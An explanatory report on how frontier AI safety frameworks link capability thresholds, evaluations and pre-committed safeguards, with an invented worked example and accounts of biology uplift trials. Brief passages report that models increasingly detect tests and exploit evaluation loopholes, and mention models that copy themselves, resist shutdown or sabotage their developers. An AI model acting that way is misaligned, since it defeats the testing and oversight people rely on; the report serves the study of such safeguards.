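# How frontier AI safety frameworks tie test results to responses decided in advance

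## What frontier safety frameworks are and how the loop works

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for testing its most capable AI models for severe risks and responding to what it finds. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The documents differ a good deal, but in most of them the company describes a dangerous ability in advance, tests its models for it, and promises particular protections if the tests find it.

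Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, called it an "if-then commitment" in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are. In Karnofsky's example, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, then consumers must have no easy way to get that help from it.

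Companies deliberately choose their responses before the model exists. Supporters of these frameworks argue that this order is necessary because a company with a finished model faces strong commercial and competitive pressure to release it, whatever the tests show. Others doubt that anyone can write good rules for a model nobody has seen, or that a company achieves much by stopping alone. In February 2026, Anthropic itself dropped its implied promise to pause.

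### Models, weights and deployment

A frontier model is one at the limit of what AI can currently do. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed figure for model size or training computing power, because the boundary moves as the technology improves. A model can therefore stop being a frontier model when more capable ones appear.

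A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output, so anyone with a copy has the model. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but Karnofsky points out that anyone with the weights can undo that training. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes attempts to make models permanently "unlearn" harmful knowledge, which other researchers reversed with fewer than 100 training examples. Stealing or publishing the weights can cancel protections that work well against ordinary users, so most frameworks treat the security of the weights as a safeguard in its own right. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared 12 frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found measures to secure the weights in 11 of them.

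Deployment means putting a model to use, and it usually starts inside the company. Staff write code and run experiments with a new model before customers get access, and even at that stage the model can do damage or be obtained by people who would misuse it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* distinguished three stages. During research, the company confines models to sealed-off test environments. During internal deployment, it tests and closely monitors their behaviour. Once the public has access, it also has to protect against large-scale misuse.

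### What counts as a severe risk

Most frameworks deal with harm on the scale of a disaster, rather than everyday faults of AI such as wrong or biased answers. Two American state laws give a rough idea of that scale. According to the summary in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage.

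METR found that three dangers come up most often in the frameworks. One is that a model could help someone make biological weapons, which many frameworks group with chemical ones. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, but a model that could stand in for an expert adviser would let many more people try. Another is that a model could automate cyberattacks, for example on power or water systems.

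Automated AI research is a less obvious risk to include because it injures nobody directly. The fear is that a model able to do the work of expert AI researchers would speed up AI development itself. Anterola and colleagues note that this capability has no single path to harm but could worsen other risks, including loss of human control over AI systems and the concentration of power. Some companies track more or fewer than these three risks. For example, Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation, while Meta's framework covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks.

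### Where the frameworks came from

The idea came from METR, then called ARC Evals and part of the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR asked each developer to state what level of capability it could handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would stop. METR wanted the policies to cover internal use as well as public release, and to give outsiders a way to check that the developer was keeping its word.

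Part of the attraction was political, because METR hoped to win over both people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it too early to worry. Development would continue unless dangerous abilities appeared, in which case it would halt until protections caught up. METR also wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not mean them as a substitute for regulation. It already saw that a cautious company might slow down while an incautious rival rushed ahead.

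Anthropic was the first major company to publish a policy, on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's post. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company committed to pause the scaling of its models or delay their deployment whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Anthropic's chief executive explained the reasoning that November at a summit in Britain. In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023) said that researchers can predict that models will get better in general but struggle to predict when a model will acquire a specific skill. He compared this to a car industry in which each new car model had some chance of gaining a dangerous new power, such as a rocket boost. A manufacturer would then have to test often, and would want to know beforehand what to do about a bad result.

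OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories listed in the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Each agreed to publish a framework stating when severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, would be "deemed intolerable". They also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep the risk below that level.

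Four more companies signed later. In METR's latest full count, from December 2025, 12 companies had published frameworks, and Anterola and colleagues still used that figure in July 2026. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Mistral AI and Zhipu AI among the signatories without a framework. The Seoul commitments are voluntary, but SB 53 now legally requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

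### The four steps

The loop begins when a company sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that it describes in advance. The company then runs evaluations, which are tests or studies of whether a model has that ability. It uses the results to make a determination, its formal verdict on whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it decides that the model has, it carries out the response its framework prescribes. The loop starts again with the next model or large upgrade.

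An invented case makes this easier to follow. Call the company Northlake and the model Wren; all the figures are fictional.

In January, before training begins, Northlake publishes a rule modelled on Karnofsky's example. A model crosses the biological threshold if it can guide someone with basic laboratory training through making and releasing a catastrophically damaging pathogen. Northlake may give users access to such a model only if determined people fail to get that guidance from it, and must keep the weights secure enough that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to steal them.

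**Evaluation.** Northlake cannot test for the ability directly, because that would mean helping novices make a weapon, so it uses stand-in tests. The easiest to run is an exam in laboratory troubleshooting, on which human experts average 70%. Answering questions is easier than coaching a novice through the real work, so a low score is good evidence that a model is well short of the threshold, but a high score alone is weak evidence that it has reached it. Northlake sets its alarm at a score of 60%. The gap between that score and the threshold is a safety buffer, which keeps a model that improves between tests from passing the threshold unnoticed.

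In June, Wren scores 52%. A team then spends two weeks on elicitation, which means trying to draw out a model's full ability. They give Wren better prompts, a search tool and some further training, and its score rises to 68%.

That sets off the alarm, so Northlake pays for a slower study. Forty novices attempt a harmless laboratory procedure that resembles the hard parts of weapons work. Twenty have Wren's help and twenty have only the internet. Nine of those with Wren succeed, compared with three of those without it.

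**Determination.** The gap between nine and three is not conclusive. If Wren made no difference, a gap at least that wide would still turn up by chance about one time in twelve, so somebody has to make a judgement. Northlake's safety staff cannot rule out that Wren is over the threshold and recommend treating it as if it were. The chief executive agrees. OpenAI divides the work similarly. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

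**Response.** Northlake now has to do what it promised in January. It moves the weights to a more secure network, trains Wren to refuse questions about weapons and adds a filter that screens conversations for them. A red team, whose job is to break these protections, succeeds in two days. Northlake fixes the flaw, the red team finds another, and the launch slips by six weeks before the attempts start to fail. If Wren had scored 35% after elicitation, Northlake would have launched on time with its ordinary protections. An if-then commitment is easier to make because the company pays for heavy safeguards only when a model seems to need them.

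Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all reached the response step in 2025, putting stronger safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models could help with biological weapons. A framework can also have more than one threshold for the same danger. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

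### How the loop can fail

If Northlake had never written a biological threshold, Wren's exam score would have triggered no response. Some frameworks do have such gaps. METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the 12 frameworks, and Anterola and colleagues point out that the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy has none for cyberattack. A company can also set a threshold in the wrong place. Bengio and colleagues found no clear methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable, or for linking a capability to an amount of risk, which leaves much to each company's judgement.

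The evaluation is just as fragile. If Northlake had stopped at the first score of 52%, it would have released Wren with no extra protection. More effort at elicitation helps with that, but may not help if a model behaves differently under test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. Tests also sometimes overstate a model's abilities. A model may do well on an exam because it memorised similar questions in training, and METR worried from the start about tests that would constantly raise false alarms.

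An executive with a launch date to meet could have determined that nine against three was inconclusive, and a statistician might well have agreed. Outsiders would have had trouble objecting because, as Anterola and colleagues note, companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, which makes it difficult for a third party to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes the frameworks as having "weak teeth", partly because they sometimes lack genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

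Even after a correct verdict, the safeguards may fail or the company may not do what it promised. According to developers' own figures for models released up to July 2025, attackers with ten attempts got past the safeguards about half the time. Bengio and colleagues (2025) report that companies have kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly and did worst on securing model weights, which is one of the main measures called for when a model crosses a threshold. Three of the 12 frameworks also contain no conditions for halting deployment, and four contain none for halting development.

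A company can also change what it promised. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, and these policies need revising because the science is young. But under a purely voluntary framework, Northlake could also revise its January rule in July, when Wren is finished and the red team is still getting past the safeguards.

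## How a capability threshold is defined

A capability threshold is usually only a sentence or two long, and the company's testers and executives later have to work from those words. Companies published their early thresholds with little explanation of how they chose them. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed criteria for choosing thresholds, and newer frameworks include some of the companies' reasoning. To define a threshold, a company starts with a harm and works out how a model could contribute to it. The company then identifies the ability the model would need and describes it in a way that someone can test.

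### From a harm to a testable sentence

The harm has to be large enough to justify expensive precautions. Karnofsky looked for threats with a substantial chance of costing society more than $10 billion, or a smaller but real chance of costing more than $100 billion. OpenAI sets a higher bar, counting harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An engineered epidemic could do enough harm to meet either standard.

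The next part is a threat model, an account of how the harm could come about. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes threat models as combinations of actors, attack pathways, bottlenecks in model capability and types of harm. In the epidemic example, the actor might be one person with a science degree, some money and a year to spare. That person would need a pathogen, the skill to produce it and a way to release it, and could fail at any of these points.

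The analyst then asks which of these obstacles a model could remove. Karnofsky pictures near-future AI as a remote worker that can converse, plan and write code but cannot do physical work. Such a model could supply expert advice. A threshold based on that ability makes sense if lack of expertise is what stops most would-be attackers, but not if they mostly fail because they cannot get the materials. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follows similar logic. The company analyses the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defines each "critical capability level", its name for a threshold, as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm.

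A better-equipped attacker faces a different barrier, and Anthropic rewrote one of its thresholds in May 2026 to reflect this. Under the February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, to produce weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. A team like that already has trained biologists, so it was unclear what kind of help would count. Under the current version, 3.4, of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses the threshold if it can replace the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. With its help, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic also lowered the level of damage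 required, from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable or worse.

Finally, the definition has to specify what testers will compare. In 2024, Anthropic compared what attackers could achieve with full access to a model against what they could achieve with the online resources available in 2023. It assumed the attackers had funding and up to a year, but no specialist knowledge at the start. OpenAI's baseline for biological and chemical threats is the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI.

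Fixing the baseline in the past keeps small gains from adding up unnoticed. Suppose Northlake, the invented company from the previous section, compared its model Wren only with the best model already on sale. If each new model added only a little to the one before, none would cross the threshold, even if the whole series had turned a helpless novice into a capable one.

Karnofsky adds that a description should be precise enough to guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For biological weapons, a model might have to walk an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Passing would not prove that the model was dangerous in the real world, but no practical test could provide stronger evidence. Karnofsky argues that if a model passes, the company should act on the assumption that there is a strong possibility it has the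 ability.

The limit eval is useful even if nobody runs it, because it shows which simpler tests are worth running. Northlake's troubleshooting exam is one of them, since a model that fails it would also fail the limit eval. Karnofsky complained that phrases in the early frameworks, such as "meaningfully improved assistance", were too vague for anyone to design a definitive test from them.

### Which dangers deserve a threshold

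Karnofsky would set thresholds only for dangerous abilities that call for measures that cost a lot or take years to prepare, such as protecting a model's weights from a well-equipped thief. If a quick and cheap measure would remove the risk, Karnofsky thinks the company should take it as soon as the risk seems plausible, without waiting for an if-then commitment to trigger it. The ability should also be one that might appear fairly soon. To limit speculation, Karnofsky mostly considers skills that some human experts already have, and asks what would happen if anyone could copy such an expert and run many copies at once.

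The damage must also remain high after society has reacted. AI-assisted fraud, for example, may fail this test because early losses would push banks to invest in better detection, perhaps with the same kind of AI, before the damage became catastrophic.

Six candidates remained on Karnofsky's list:

- advising a nonexpert on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction
- helping a moderately resourced state to deploy far more damaging weapons of this kind
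- making professional persuasion much more effective for the money spent
- greatly strengthening the cyber operations of a moderately resourced state
- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws
- automating or dramatically accelerating research on AI itself

Karnofsky presented the list in December 2024 as a sketch to provoke discussion. At the time, nobody had published an in-depth threat model for any of its six items.

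OpenAI has its own five criteria. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way with the tools of 2021. It must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI keeps a separate list, for further research, of some dangers that do not yet meet the criteria, including nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves and resist shutdown.

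These criteria leave room for disagreement, most clearly over cyberattacks. OpenAI set a threshold because automation could shift the advantage from defenders towards attackers. In 2024, Anthropic listed the same ability for investigation but set no threshold, partly because defenders might use it too. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework still has none. Both companies are guessing whether attackers or defenders will gain more, which cannot be determined by testing a single model's capabilities.

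### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, whereas a risk threshold specifies the acceptable chance of harm. People ultimately care about risk, so a company might prefer to set its limit directly in terms of risk.

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that 200 people a year attempt a mass-casualty biological attack, and that 0.01% of attempts succeed without AI. That makes 0.02 expected successful attacks a year, or one every 50 years. If Wren went on sale without safeguards and raised the success rate to 0.05%, the expected number would rise to 0.10 a year, or one every ten years. Wren would therefore add 0.08 expected successful attacks a year.

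Now suppose Northlake has decided to tolerate no more than 0.01 additional attacks a year, or one per century. Dividing 0.01 by 200 attempts gives the largest acceptable rise in the success rate, which is 0.005 percentage points. Wren's rise of 0.04 points is eight times that limit. The same calculation can account for safeguards. If a filter prevented 90% of the extra successes, Wren would add only 0.008 attacks a year, and Northlake could release it.

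The answer depends on numbers that nobody knows. If there are only 20 attempts a year, Wren adds 0.008 attacks a year and passes without a filter. More people might also try if a model could help them. If the number of attempts doubled to 400 while the success rate rose to 0.05%, Wren would add 0.18 attacks a year. Northlake also couldn't measure success rates this small. It would need roughly 30,000 people in each group of its trial, instead of the 20 it had, to have a good chance of distinguishing 0.01% from 0.05%.

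Companies use capability thresholds because they can assess them by testing the model directly. Northlake can find out in a few weeks whether Wren helps novices through a difficult laboratory procedure, without first agreeing on how many terrorists there are. The test result also stays the same if a rival releases a model or a government improves its vaccine stocks, although the risk may change a great deal.

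Setting a capability threshold still involves estimating risk. Somebody has to decide how much help is "significant", which requires a guess about attackers and a view about how much harm is tolerable. Karnofsky accepts that such judgement calls will always play a large part, and wants the public to have a say in them because they involve values. A published risk threshold would at least let outsiders see the number and dispute it.

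Google DeepMind assesses capability first and then risk. It considers a model acceptable to deploy if it reaches none of the company's capability thresholds, because such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to a disaster. If a model does reach one, the company assesses whether safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to "an acceptable level", considering factors that a capability test doesn't measure, such as how many people will have access and how often anyone has attempted this kind of misuse. It gives no figure for acceptable risk and says that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

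### The current thresholds compared

The table paraphrases OpenAI's April 2025 framework, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's and version 3.4 of Anthropic's. OpenAI's framework defines two capability levels. "High" covers abilities that significantly increase existing dangers, and "Critical" covers those that could create a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

| Danger | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
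|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | **High:** gives people with basic training meaningful help that enables them to create a known threat. **Critical:** enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole production process without human intervention. | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Also covers radiological and nuclear weapons. | **Known weapons:** significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and use, weapons with catastrophic potential. **New weapons:** replaces the scarce specialists that a well-resourced team would otherwise need. |
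| Cyberattack | **High:** removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. **Critical:** finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal. | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. | No threshold. |
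| AI research | **High:** is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. **Critical:** is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustainably for several months. | **Acceleration:** has been used to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. **Automation:** can do all the work of any Google team improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. |
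| Manipulation | No threshold. | Can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a reasonable expectation. | No threshold. |
| Models acting against their developers | No threshold, but on the list for further research. | A lower "tracked" level: is stealthy and aware enough of its situation that Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control. | Has enough access, autonomy and capacity for deception that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. |

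OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for known biological weapons describe almost the same person, someone with basic technical training. Google DeepMind's 2024 threshold, quoted by Karnofsky, was similar and concerned a model capable of "significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats". The current version refers to expected harm instead, so the capability threshold now includes part of a risk threshold. This has the advantage of covering any attacker with modest means, whether novice or not. But testers cannot determine whether a model meets the threshold from an experiment with novices alone, because they also have to estimate how much harm the extra help would cause.

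The difference matters for a model that can't help beginners but can replace a top specialist for a team of trained biologists. Such a model would cross Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, and probably OpenAI's Critical level if the resulting weapon were dangerous enough. Whether it would cross Google DeepMind's threshold depends on if the team counts as medium-resourced and on what the company's "reference scenarios" contain.

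Google DeepMind also sets two kinds of lower threshold. "Alert thresholds" sit slightly below the critical levels and provide the safety buffer. Tracked levels, added in April 2026, cover harm that is significant but less than severe. A model can reach a tracked level without being close to causing a catastrophe.

### How Anthropic redrafted its AI research threshold

A model's ability to do AI research is harder to fit into this method, because it is dangerous mainly in that it brings other dangerous capabilities sooner. Anthropic therefore has to define how fast AI progress must be to cause concern, and it has changed that definition several times since introducing the threshold in October 2024.

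Under Anthropic's initial definition, a model would cross the threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher, judged by its performance on representative tasks. A model would also cross the threshold if it caused a "dramatic acceleration" in AI development, which Anthropic defined as two years of progress, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024, in a single year.

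Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with gains from better methods. It estimated that computing power had grown 4.2 times a year, and that better algorithms and improvements made after training had multiplied the yearly growth by a further 2.8 and 3 respectively. Together that is about 35 times a year, which compounds to roughly 1,000 times over two years.

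The junior-researcher test would catch a model early, before it had much effect on the company's overall speed. It could miss a model that couldn't do a whole job but made every senior researcher much faster. The acceleration test might catch that model if the total effect was large enough. But that test didn't consider what caused the acceleration, so a company could reach a thousandfold increase by buying a huge number of chips, with little help from AI.

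In March 2025, Anthropic split the two alternatives into separate thresholds, with stricter security for acceleration. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model still counted as safely below both if it could not independently do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. This test can't rule out either threshold once models can do such tasks. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) still judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below the junior-researcher threshold, but said that ruling out that threshold with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

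Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the junior-researcher test. Anthropic would now consider the threshold met if it determined that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. A model could therefore replace every junior researcher without crossing the threshold if overall progress did not speed up enough. However, Anthropic said it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

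Readers also noticed that doubling progress could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. The two can differ greatly, because a researcher who designs twice as many experiments may still have to wait for the same chips to run them. On 2 April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate at which capabilities improve. In an example in version 3.1 of the policy, effective compute normally grows ninefold each year. Doubling that rate means fitting two years of growth into one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

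These changes, which Anthropic described as clarifications, altered what would cross the threshold. Anthropic replaced the 2018–2024 baseline with the progress it would expect without significant help from AI. A doubling now counted only if it was plausible that automation was substantially responsible, so one achieved by buying more chips or hiring more people no longer qualified. Anthropic also added another way to cross the threshold, which was for a model to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, even if the company had not yet used it and progress had not accelerated.

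The April version applies if Anthropic has come to "observe or expect" the doubling. A test based only on observation would trigger the response late, because the company might need most of a year to establish that a year's progress had doubled, and by then the faster research would already have produced its results. A forecast can trigger the response in time, but it is easier to dispute, and a company under pressure could change its expectations more easily than its records. The 2024 policy already referred to progress that Anthropic had "observed or projected".

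The April baseline raised another difficulty, as an invented case shows. Suppose Northlake's progress has never been faster than ninefold a year. Chips become scarce, and progress would fall to threefold a year without AI, but AI systems doing research keep it at ninefold. Two years at threefold also multiply to nine, so Northlake is progressing at double the rate it would expect without AI, even though it is moving no faster than before.

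Under the April wording, Northlake would probably have met the doubling part of the test. In July, Anthropic ruled this case out by also requiring progress to be double the fastest rate sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. For Northlake, that would mean an 81-fold increase. Anthropic also used to ask whether the trend "could" lead to still greater acceleration, and now asks whether this "seems likely". It reasons that if AI is only offsetting a slowdown elsewhere, progress may well continue at the same pace. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and admits that this has been difficult to define.

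That is a reasonable threshold if the concern is runaway speed. But in the invented case, AI does much of Northlake's research, so a model with hidden aims would have many chances to tamper with its successors even at an ordinary pace. Anthropic has to rely on its separate threshold for misaligned AI to cover that danger.

The same acceleration could meet one company's threshold and not another's. Google DeepMind's acceleration level depends only on what has already happened, although its automation level could apply before any speed-up. OpenAI's Critical level can be met by either an early sign, a superhuman research scientist, or a late one, progress at five times the 2024 speed. If AI tripled the pace of progress for a year and looked likely to increase it further, Anthropic's threshold would apply, and Google DeepMind's probably would too. OpenAI's Critical level would not apply unless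 the company also judged that it had a superhuman researcher.

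## How a model is tested against a threshold

Companies use several kinds of stand-in tests for the most dangerous abilities, usually starting with the quickest. In an automated test, software gives the model questions or tasks and grades the results. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and rate what they receive. A controlled trial, often called an uplift trial, compares people who have access to the model with people who don't.

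Biology is the best documented case, largely because Anthropic publishes a long "system card" of test results with each new model. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven companies and lists a trial on biological weapons only for Anthropic.

### Ruling an ability out and establishing it

A test can rule out an ability if any model with that ability would almost certainly pass. It can establish the ability only if a model without it would almost certainly fail, and few tests meet both conditions.

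Suppose that Northlake, the fictional company from earlier sections, has 100 models like Wren, and that 20 of them could really coach a novice through weapons work. Its troubleshooting exam is easier than coaching, so 19 of those 20 pass, but so do 40 of the 80 harmless models. Only one of the 41 models that fail is dangerous, so a failure is very reassuring. A pass is much harder to interpret, because 19 of the 59 models that pass, about a third, are dangerous.

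Suppose Northlake gives the same models a much harder test, in which novices must complete a realistic laboratory project with the model's help. Fourteen of the dangerous models pass, and only two of the harmless ones. Since 14 of the 16 models that pass are dangerous, a pass is now strong evidence of danger. But six of the 84 models that fail are dangerous too, so failing this test is less reassuring than failing the exam.

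Until recently, companies could rely on exam-style tests. Models did worse than experts on the biology tests, which helped to rule out the risk (METR, 2026). In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, and models have since outperformed experts on most of the other biology tests.

Anthropic's models pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, though those tests don't make a strong case that the risk is high either. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity".

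### Automated tests

The questions o3 answered so well come from the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems and includes images. Test-takers must pick every correct statement from a list. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) explains that the human experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI models and colleagues. The experts averaged 0.221. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released that September, the model scored 0.58.

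Anthropic combines this test with two long tasks in which the model must plan the whole process of acquiring a pathogen. It counts a score above 0.80 as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. All three results relate to Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, which covers help the model could give to people with basic technical training. They show that the model has relevant knowledge and can organise it, but not that a beginner could follow its advice in a laboratory.

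Another test is hard to interpret whatever the score. Companies that sell custom DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences. The test measures whether a model can design fragments that get past this screening and still assemble into a virus. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten. But the automatic grading may accept designs that would never produce a working virus and reject others that might. Anthropic plans to drop the test.

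Testing against the threshold for new weapons requires harder tasks. In one, the model receives data on a set of RNA sequences, predicts how well other sequences will perform and then designs better ones. Dyno Therapeutics, the biotechnology company that supplies the task, has given it to 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology. Mythos 5.1 scored above the group's 90th percentile at prediction. Anthropic calls this an early indicator that is "necessary but insufficient", since designing sequences is only one part of developing a weapon.

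Automated tests are cheap to run but can be expensive to create. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, cost $2.9 million. But a company can rerun such tests on every new model, and on several versions of a model during training.

### Expert red-teaming

Red-teamers can follow up a vague answer, challenge a mistake or change their approach, which a fixed exam doesn't allow. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. A 0 means the model adds nothing useful to textbooks and simple web searches, a 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time, and a 3 means using it is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist. A 4 requires insights that few experts could provide.

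The biologists gave a median rating of 2. Two chemists rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given one of Anthropic's models a 4. This matters because the threshold for new weapons is about replacing world-leading specialists.

The reviewers' comments are more informative than their ratings. The reviewers found quantities that were off by a factor of ten or more, and guessed figures for yields and doses. The model's plans were too optimistic, though it readily revised them when challenged. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. A model like this could help an expert a good deal and still mislead a beginner.

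The weakness of red-teaming is that it relies on the impressions of a few people. The three chemists' ratings differed by almost the full width of the scale. Experts also can't forget what they know, so their success with a model doesn't show that a novice would succeed.

Anthropic has tried to measure more directly whether a model can make up for missing expertise. In June 2026, it reported an exercise with the earlier Mythos 5 in which six biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using AI models. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the three pairs with a generalist outscored all three pairs with a specialist. The graders estimated that such plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

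In September, Anthropic reported a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1, and this time the specialist teams did slightly better. With five or six teams, one good or bad plan can change which group does better, so the change is not evidence that the newer model is less useful. The generalists and specialists performed similarly both times, which is the more reliable finding.

### Controlled trials

People who use a model in a test may do well because they are already capable or because the answers are easy to find online. A control group with only internet access shows how well they would have done without the model.

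In a small Anthropic trial included in the Future of Life Institute's comparison, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of steps. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials showed notable uplift, which contributed to its decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

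In April 2026, Anthropic published a virology protocol trial for the model Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the results, reports that participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Claude Opus 4.6. It also reports that average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview working as an agent.

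The June system card for Mythos 5 contains two more trials:

- **Biology.** Five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of AI models, developed catastrophic scenarios. They reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but every plan had at least one critical gap. Anthropic mentions no teams working without the model, so this was not a controlled comparison in the usual sense.
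- **Chemistry.** Seven chemists with PhDs worked with the model and three worked with only the internet. Anthropic found significant uplift over the control group. With three people in that group, however, one unusually strong or weak chemist could change the comparison a great deal.

Zhang and colleagues ran a larger, computer-based study. The 57 participants, who had little or no experience of complex biology experiments, worked on problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (uncertainty range 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets that had expert scores, novices with models scored higher than experts who had only the internet.

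*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial that required participants to do hands-on laboratory work, such as keeping cells alive and handling a pipette. The trial recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous content. The other 76 had only the internet.

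For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in four-hour sessions on five harmless tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions. Participants had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

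The main measure was success in all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models seemed most useful for growing cells, where 68.8% of people with them succeeded and 55.3% of people without. That difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. People with models also tended to get further before they failed, and their completion rate was higher for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

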